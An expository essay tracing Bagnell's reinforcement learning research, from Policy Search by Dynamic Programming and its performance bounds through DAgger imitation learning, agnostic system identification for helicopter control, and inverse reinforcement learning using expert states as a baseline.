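*Policy Search by Dynamic Programming* (Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, 2003) describes an algorithm that works backward in time, as dynamic programming does, but stores policies instead of values. Kakade's doctoral thesis of the same year also contains the algorithm and its main proof.

PSDP needs a horizon of *T* steps, a class Π of simple policies, and a baseline distribution μₜ for each time step, which is a guess at how often a good policy visits each state at that time. It starts with the last decision and works back to the first, choosing

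πₜ = the policy π′ in Π that maximises E[ V(π′, πₜ₊₁, …, π_T₋₁)(*s*) ], with *s* drawn from μₜ.

The result is a separate rule for each time step. With two possible actions, each stage works as follows:

1. Draw a set of states from μₜ.
2. From each state, try each action once or more, then follow the stored policies to the end and record the total reward.
3. Label the state with the action that did better, and weight it by the difference in reward.
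4. Train a classifier to predict the labels, with mistakes on heavily weighted states costing more, and store it as πₜ.

The weights matter when no policy in the class can choose the best action in every state. Suppose three states look identical to the controller. Going left is better by 0.1 in two of them, and going right is better by 0.5 in the third. An ordinary classifier would follow the majority and go left, losing 0.5 in total, while the weighted classifier would go right and lose 0.2.

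Standard supervised learning can therefore handle most of the policy search. If a linear rule can label every sample correctly, linear programming finds one. Otherwise, finding the best linear rule is NP-hard, but Bagnell and colleagues cite a polynomial-time method whose weighted error is at most *n* + 1 times the minimum, where *n* is the number of features. In some experiments they used weighted logistic regression instead.

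PSDP measures the rewards that the stored policies earn, so it does not pass on inflated estimates. If the rule for step 8 is poor in some state, runs through that state earn little, and PSDP can choose a rule for step 7 that avoids it.

### The bound on performance

The guarantee compares PSDP's policy π with any reference policy made up of rules from Π. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and V is the total reward divided by *T*, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Let ε be the most by which any stage falls short of the best rule in Π, averaged over μₜ. Let *d* be the distance Σ|μₜ(*s*) − μₜʳᵉᶠ(*s*)| between the baseline and the reference policy's state distribution, summed over states and averaged over time. Then

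V(π) ≥ V(ref) − *T*ε − *Td*.

The proof replaces the reference policy with PSDP's policy one decision at a time. Consider a hybrid that follows the reference policy before step *t* and PSDP's policy from then on. Letting the reference policy also make decision *t* changes only that decision, in states that the reference policy reaches. Adding up these changes gives

V(ref) − V(π) = Σ E[ V(refₜ, πₜ₊₁, …)(*s*) − V(πₜ, πₜ₊₁, …)(*s*) ],

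with *s* drawn from the reference policy's distribution at time *t*. Drawing *s* from μₜ instead changes each term by at most the distance between the two distributions, which adds at most *Td* over all the steps. Under μₜ, each term is at most ε, because refₜ is one of the rules that PSDP could have chosen. This adds at most *T*ε. In the printed proof, two intermediate lines have a minus sign before the distance term where a plus is needed, but the last line and the theorem are correct.

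For *T* = 10, ε = 0.01 and *d* = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The bound doesn't depend on PSDP's own state distribution, so the designer only has to guess which states a good policy would visit. The error is also an average over states, which supervised learning can control, rather than the worst error in any state. But the bound weakens quickly as the horizon grows. With 2,000 steps, a distance of 0.0005 allows a loss of 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

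Better training cannot reduce the *Td* term. The textbook chapter gives a different bound, in which the baseline's error multiplies ε:

V(π) ≥ V(ref) − Σ ε × max over *s* of [ μₜʳᵉᶠ(*s*) / μₜ(*s*) ].

ε measures the shortfall from the best of all policies, including those outside Π, so a class that is too simple keeps ε large. Suppose the reference policy spreads its time evenly over half the states and the baseline is uniform over all of them. The distance *d* is then 1, which makes the first bound useless. The largest ratio is only 2, so with *T* = 10 and ε = 0.01 the second bound limits the loss to 0.2, and reducing ε to 0.001 lowers the limit to 0.02.

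The second bound fails when the baseline leaves out a state. If the reference policy visits that state 1 per cent of the time, the ratio is infinite, while the distance may be only 0.02. The chapter therefore advises designers to spread their best guess over neighbouring states, even if this means fewer samples of the most likely ones.

### Mazes, a walking robot and two poles

Policies that change with time are especially useful when the controller can't see the full state. In the paper's hallway maze, the goal is in the middle and the interior cells all look the same. A fixed policy that always goes right in those cells never reaches the goal from the right-hand side. Choosing at random eventually works, but the time it takes grows at least with the square of the hallway's length. PSDP found a policy that goes right for long enough to clear the left half, then goes left. Bagnell and colleagues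 proved that, for controllers without memory, the best deterministic policy that varies with time is at least as good as any policy that chooses at random.

They tested PSDP on three mazes, counting the total steps to the goal from all starting cells.

| Maze | PSDP, uniform baseline | PSDP, iterated | Best fixed deterministic rule | Optimum with unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 21 | 21 | ∞ | 18 |
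| McCallum | 55 | 48 | ∞ | 39 |
| Sutton | 412 | 412 | 416 | at least 408 |

The iterated version runs PSDP, measures how often the resulting policy visits each state, and uses that distribution as the next baseline. If every stage is solved exactly, performance can't fall, because ε and *d* are both zero when the old policy is the reference. In McCallum's maze, iteration reduced the excess over the optimum from 41 to 23 per cent. Each calculation took less than a second, but the problems were tiny. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, and PSDP avoids that difficulty only because the baseline supplies part of the answer.

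The walking robot had two legs without knees and swung along a bar, with a single motor at the hip. Atkeson and Morimoto had controlled it with differential dynamic programming, which needs locally quadratic costs and so cannot penalise a fall directly. Bagnell and colleagues rewarded the robot for each step it stayed upright, and penalised effort and deviations from a speed of 0.4 metres per second. They generated the baseline states with a parametric policy search. PSDP's policy had a 31 per cent lower cost per step than the policy from that search, but they gave no comparable figure for Atkeson and Morimoto's method.

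PSDP could even make the robot walk without any observations by learning a fixed sequence of torques, though the robot walked less well and was easier to destabilize. The textbook chapter describes this experiment but cites *Covariant Policy Search* for it, because its footnotes swap the references to the two 2003 papers.

In the third test, a cart had to balance two poles. The policy was a linear rule on six variables: the cart's position and velocity, and each pole's angle and angular velocity. With a Gaussian baseline centred on zero, a horizon of 2,000 steps and 5,000 samples per stage, PSDP balanced both poles. The theorem's bound is almost certainly too loose to be informative at that horizon, so the theorem can hardly explain this success.

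### Baselines, resets and cost

The designer has to supply the baseline, which may come from a heuristic controller, knowledge of the task or an expert's demonstrations. A poor baseline can leave out important states. Iteration can refine it, but a policy that never visits a useful region provides no samples there.

PSDP also has to start runs from the states it draws. A simulator can place a robot in mid-stride with chosen joint velocities, but a real robot can usually return only to a few stable positions. Trying every action from exactly the same state is harder still. Training is therefore often done in a simulator, and the bound then covers performance only in the simulated system. Model error, which Bagnell and Schneider had faced with the helicopter, remains a problem.

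The number of simulated steps needed to run every sample to the end grows with the square of the horizon. For the two poles, 5,000 full runs at each of 2,000 stages would take about 10 billion steps, while one-step value backups with the same number of samples would take 10 million. The extra computation is worthwhile only if those backups would have amplified errors badly.

The textbook chapter says that practitioners use PSDP much less than policy gradients or online forms of approximate dynamic programming. Agarwal and colleagues think storage is the likelier explanation, because PSDP and conservative policy iteration both add a policy at every iteration, while a natural gradient method keeps updating a single set of parameters. Slow convergence is not the reason, since according to them Scherrer showed in 2014 that the number of iterations grows only with log(1/ε) for PSDP, compared with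 1/ε² for conservative policy iteration, where ε is the remaining optimisation error.

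## From model error to imitation learning

Bagnell worked on learning from experts before he began his 2001 work on faulty models. Two years before the helicopter flight, in *Stabilizing Human Control Strategies through Reinforcement Learning*, Nechyba and Bagnell (1999) used reinforcement learning to repair driving models learned from a person.

His later papers on imitation learning, which means learning a policy from an expert's demonstrations or corrections, credit one idea from the early research, PSDP's baseline distribution. It is harder to establish whether the helicopter work or worst-case planning also influenced them.

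### Repairing a learned driver

A driver called Larry drove two random 20-kilometre roads in a simulator, taking about ten minutes for each. Nechyba and Bagnell fitted a model to the first run and kept the second for testing. They used a neural network for steering, which varies smoothly. Pedal use involves sudden switches between accelerating and braking, which a smooth function reproduces badly. To model the pedals, they sorted the inputs (recent motion, recent controls and the visible road) into 512 groups. In each group, the model chose among eight pedal actions at random, in the proportions Larry had used.

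This hybrid model's driving had a similarity of 0.57 to Larry's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that also used neural networks for the pedals scored only 0.08, but it stayed on the road more reliably. Larry sometimes came close to the edge and braked just in time, and a model that picks its actions at random may brake a moment too late.

Nechyba and Bagnell treated the task as a POMDP with a reward of −1 for every step off the road. If the car lost sight of the road, they also penalised the previous 50 steps before returning it to the start. Without this penalty, the learner might have learned to crash as a quick way back to a good position. They then looked for situations in which the model did worse than average and one action was clearly better than its usual mixture. They moved 5 per cent of the probability mass to the better action in those situations and left the rest of the policy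 unchanged.

| Driver | Average speed (mph) | Off road (%) | Similarity to Larry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry | 73.1 | 1.63 | 0.75 (between his two runs) |
| Original model | 72.4 | 9.02 | 0.57 |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 70.1 | 1.23 | 0.45 |

The original model rarely went more than 5 kilometres without losing the road completely, while the repaired one finished 100-kilometre courses. Nechyba and Bagnell called the loss of fidelity small, though similarity fell by about a fifth. The experiment covered only one driver in one simulator. The repair worked by letting the model drive and correcting it in the situations its own mistakes produced. This is also the central idea of Bagnell's best-known work on imitation.

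### How copying errors compound

The simplest way to imitate an expert, called behavioural cloning, is to train a classifier on the states the expert visited and the actions the expert took there. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the inputs at test time resemble those in training, but a controller's actions affect its later inputs. A small steering error can take a car to a position the expert was never in. The classifier has no examples from there, so it is likely to make another error.

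Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how much worse than the expert a copy can do. If a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert at an average rate ε in the states the expert visits, the copy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 100, the highest total cost possible.

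This worst case can occur. Suppose a policy always errs on the first of 100 steps and never again in the expert's states. Its average error rate is 0.01, but if the first mistake is irreversible, it incurs the full cost on all 100 steps. If the errors are instead spread evenly, with a 1 per cent chance at each step, irreversible mistakes add an expected cost of about 37.

The bound can be much tighter if ε is instead the error rate in the states that the *learner* visits. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The extra cost is then at most *uT*ε. If a mistake adds at most 1 to the total cost, so that *u* = 1, the bound for the same numbers is 1 instead of 100. If recovery takes five steps that each add 1, the bound is 5. If the mistake sends the car off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is 100 again. The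 improvement therefore requires both recoverable mistakes and accuracy in the states the learner visits, and demonstrations alone do not ensure that accuracy.

The proof reverses the hybrid policies used in the proof for PSDP. Its hybrid follows the learned policy first and the expert afterwards, so the proof measures errors in the states the learner reaches.

### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects examples from those states:

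1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a policy to copy the recorded actions.
2. Run the learned policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action is right in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions while the learner runs, which keeps a poor first policy from filling the data with irrelevant states.

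The guarantee comes from online learning, in which a learner chooses repeatedly and sees the loss after each choice. A "no-regret" method's average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. If DAgger trains its policies with such a method, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *T*, at least one of them has an error rate on the states it visits close to that of the best single policy on all the collected data. The guarantee is only useful if some policy in the class can copy the expert well across all those states.

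Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on a racing game, in which a linear controller steered a kart using a small image of the screen. The track floats in space, so the kart falls off if it turns badly. Training on more of the expert's laps did not improve plain copying, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovery. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell after 15 rounds of training, while with an earlier iterative method it still fell about twice a lap after 20.

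In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained only on its play never learned what to do when pressed against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but later ones were trained on the expert's actions for those positions and eventually travelled about 3,000 units per stage out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

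A third test, on handwritten words, shows that the benefit depends on how strongly a learner's output affects its later input. The program read each word letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue. Plain training gave 83.6 per cent accuracy and DAgger 85.5 per cent. The gap is small, and a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input.

PSDP trains on states from a baseline distribution that its designer chooses before learning starts, while DAgger keeps adding the states its policies encounter to its training set. DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action in any state the learner reaches. PSDP doesn't need an expert, but it needs a reward and a way to start runs from chosen states.

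The 1999 driving model was also trained in states it reached itself, but with a penalty for leaving the road instead of an expert's corrections. This similarity does not prove that DAgger came from the earlier work. Ross and colleagues presented DAgger as an improvement on methods that Ross and Bagnell had published in 2010, and they cited conservative policy iteration as a related approach. They cited none of Bagnell's papers from 1999 to 2003.

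### Learning a model where the controller goes

The link to the early work is much clearer in Ross and Bagnell's *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), which applies DAgger's loop to the model instead of the policy. Earlier guarantees for learned models assumed that the real system belonged to the class of models being considered. Ross and Bagnell called their approach "agnostic" because it does not make this assumption.

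They began with the usual procedure of collecting data, fitting a model and computing a controller for it. Where data are scarce, the model may greatly underestimate costs, and the resulting controller may then steer the system into those regions, as Schneider had found with his simulated cart in 1996. A designer who collects all the data in advance can't know which regions the controller will steer into, so the data have to cover every region.

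Their alternative collects data in rounds. In each round, half the samples come from running the current controller on the real system and half from an exploration distribution, a guess at the states and actions of a good policy. The learner then refits the model to all the data so far and computes a new controller.

Let J be a policy's expected discounted cost, so that lower is better. For the best policy π found in this way and any comparison policy π′,

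J(π) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + *c* × *H* × (ε_model + ε_regret).

Here ε_plan is the planner's average shortfall under the learned models. ε_model is the prediction error of the best model in the class on the collected data, and ε_regret shrinks to zero over the rounds. *H* is γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of the per-step cost. The factor *c* is the largest ratio of a state-action pair's frequency under π′ to its frequency under the exploration distribution.

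Suppose γ = 0.9, costs per step lie between 0 and 1, *c* = 2 and ε_model = 0.001. With perfect planning and enough rounds, the loss is at most 2 × 90 × 0.001 = 0.18, while total cost can reach 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 19.8 and total cost can reach 100, so the guarantee is much weaker for long tasks. If the exploration distribution omits something that the comparison policy does, *c* is infinite and there is no guarantee.

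The textbook's bound for PSDP contains a similar ratio. Ross and Bagnell wrote that their approach builds on how PSDP and conservative policy iteration explore, and they named human demonstrations as one source of a good exploration distribution.

The 2012 method, however, handles model error by returning to certainty equivalence and using the next round of data to expose each model's errors, instead of the averaging or worst-case planning of 2001. The 2001 search also penalised any simulated flight that left the region covered by the pilot's data, while the 2012 method collects new data wherever the controller goes. This can correct unanticipated errors, but it requires running poor early controllers on the real system, which is a serious drawback when a crash would destroy the machine.

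Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. In one task, the helicopter had to hover in strong random disturbances, and one version added a delay in the controls. The delay made the next state depend on information missing from the current one, so no model in the class could be exact. In the other task, a "nose-in funnel", the helicopter had to circle a point with its nose towards the centre.

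They tried three exploration distributions: small random variations around the desired path, an expert controller's flights, and the same controller's flights with extra noise. The iterative method learned good controllers with all three, whereas collecting all the data in advance worked with only one in each hovering task. The iterative method eventually hovered better than the expert controller, which relied on a linear approximation of the true dynamics near the hover point. That approximation was less accurate in the states the disturbances pushed the helicopter into.

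An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng used expert data only in the first round. It improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attributed to a lack of exploration. They also explained that the even split matters because, if the exploration data become a small share of the total, the model that fits best overall may fit them poorly. Their review of related work discusses Abbeel and Ng's method but not the 2001 flight. The flight may plausibly have prompted this research, since Bagnell was dealing with the same kind of failure on the same kind of machine, but they do not say so.

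More data cannot reduce ε_plan, which is a problem for Monte Carlo planners. They estimate an action's value by simulating many random futures, and in complex problems they are usually far from optimal. DAgger is guaranteed to produce a policy nearly as good as the plan from the most accurate model in the class only if the planner is near-optimal. Talvitie (2015), in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning*, found that DAgger can perform poorly with a weaker planner. A version designed for Monte Carlo planning did far better in some cases where the original failed.

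### Learning what the expert wants

All these methods for learning a model assume that the reward or cost is known. If a designer rewards a delivery robot only for speed, it may cut across flower beds. Planning for the worst plausible dynamics would not correct this, because the robot would still be rewarded only for speed. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this problem by inferring a reward from demonstrations.

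The difficulty, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, is that infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every action optimal. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Bagnell published with Brian Ziebart and others in 2008, describes each path by a list of features, such as its length or the number of flower beds crossed. It looks for a probability distribution over paths that matches the expert's average features and is otherwise as random as possible. When the dynamics are deterministic, the solution has the form

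p(τ) ∝ exp(*w* · *f*(τ)),

where *f*(τ) lists the features of path τ and *w* holds the learned weights. Two paths with equal scores are equally likely, and a path that scores 1 higher is about 2.7 times as likely. The method therefore doesn't have to treat an expert's occasional detour as optimal.

### The expert's states as a baseline

According to *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, the textbook chapter on PSDP, human performance can often supply the algorithm's baseline distribution. Swamy, Choudhury, Bagnell and colleagues built new algorithms on this idea in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

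A typical inverse reinforcement learning algorithm guesses a reward, solves a full reinforcement learning problem for it, compares the result with the expert's behaviour, and repeats. In the worst case, each of these problems takes a number of trials that grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions per step, there are about a million action sequences over 20 steps and about a trillion over 40. This search is inefficient because the expert's demonstrations already show which states a good policy visits.

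They describe their first algorithm, Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP), as a version of PSDP. It uses the states in the demonstrations as its baseline. Since the true reward is unknown, at each stage it picks the rule that minimises the largest shortfall from the expert across a class of possible rewards. The number of trials per stage grows in proportion to *T*³.

As in the robust planning work of 2001, this is a game against an opponent, but here the opponent picks the reward instead of the dynamics. Such games are common in the field, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

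Because MMDP starts in the expert's states, its total loss can reach *T*²ε, as with plain copying. (This matches PSDP's bound for a perfect baseline, once total rewards replace averages over time.) MMDP can still do better than copying, for example in a corridor with three rows where the learner earns 1 per step in the top two. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose that the rule already learned for step 2 has a 10 per cent chance of moving down, and that all later rules go straight ahead. A copy of the expert also goes straight at step 1, so it has a 10 per cent chance of spending 99 of its 100 steps in the bottom row, an expected loss of 9.9. MMDP tests each first action together with the later rules and so learns to move up first. A slip at step 2 then only returns it to the middle row, and it loses nothing.

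Swamy and colleagues ran their experiments with a related method that learns one policy for all time steps, because some tasks lasted 1,000 steps and MMDP would have needed a separate policy for each step. Their practical algorithm, FILTER, starts some runs in expert states and the rest in the usual way. With 25 demonstrations per task, it found strong policies faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning in four of five simulated environments. Starting half the runs in expert states worked best for walking and running tasks, and starting all of them there worked best in mazes, where exploration is hardest. The experiments support using expert states as a baseline but do not test MMDP's backward construction. Like PSDP, these methods need a simulator or machine that can start from any chosen state.

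Expert states are a poor baseline if the learner can't behave like the expert. If the expert jumps across a ditch and the learner can't jump, practice on the far side is of little use, and the learner needs examples from the path around the ditch. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) proves more generally that when no policy in the class matches the expert, starting states that also cover the best achievable policy lead to better results. The textbook's advice to spread PSDP's baseline over neighbouring states has a similar purpose.

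Bagnell's students still use the idea. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026), a doctoral thesis that Bagnell co-supervised, has a chapter on starting from expert states. The chapter is part of Swamy's search for algorithms that learn to recover from mistakes without exploring everywhere.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury, Bagnell and colleagues asked why training a reward model on human preferences and then applying reinforcement learning gives better results than training the language model on the preferences directly. The usual argument for letting a learner practice, which DAgger embodies, is that it can find out how to recover from its own mistakes. They doubted that this applies to a language model that can't delete what it has written.

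They proved that, under idealised assumptions, the two approaches give the same result if the reward model and the language model can represent equivalent sets of functions. Their favoured explanation for the difference in practice is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A simple reward model is then easier to learn from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The 2023 paper had listed this narrower search among the benefits of inverse reinforcement learning, so the argument continues Bagnell's work on learning rewards more directly than his work on model error.
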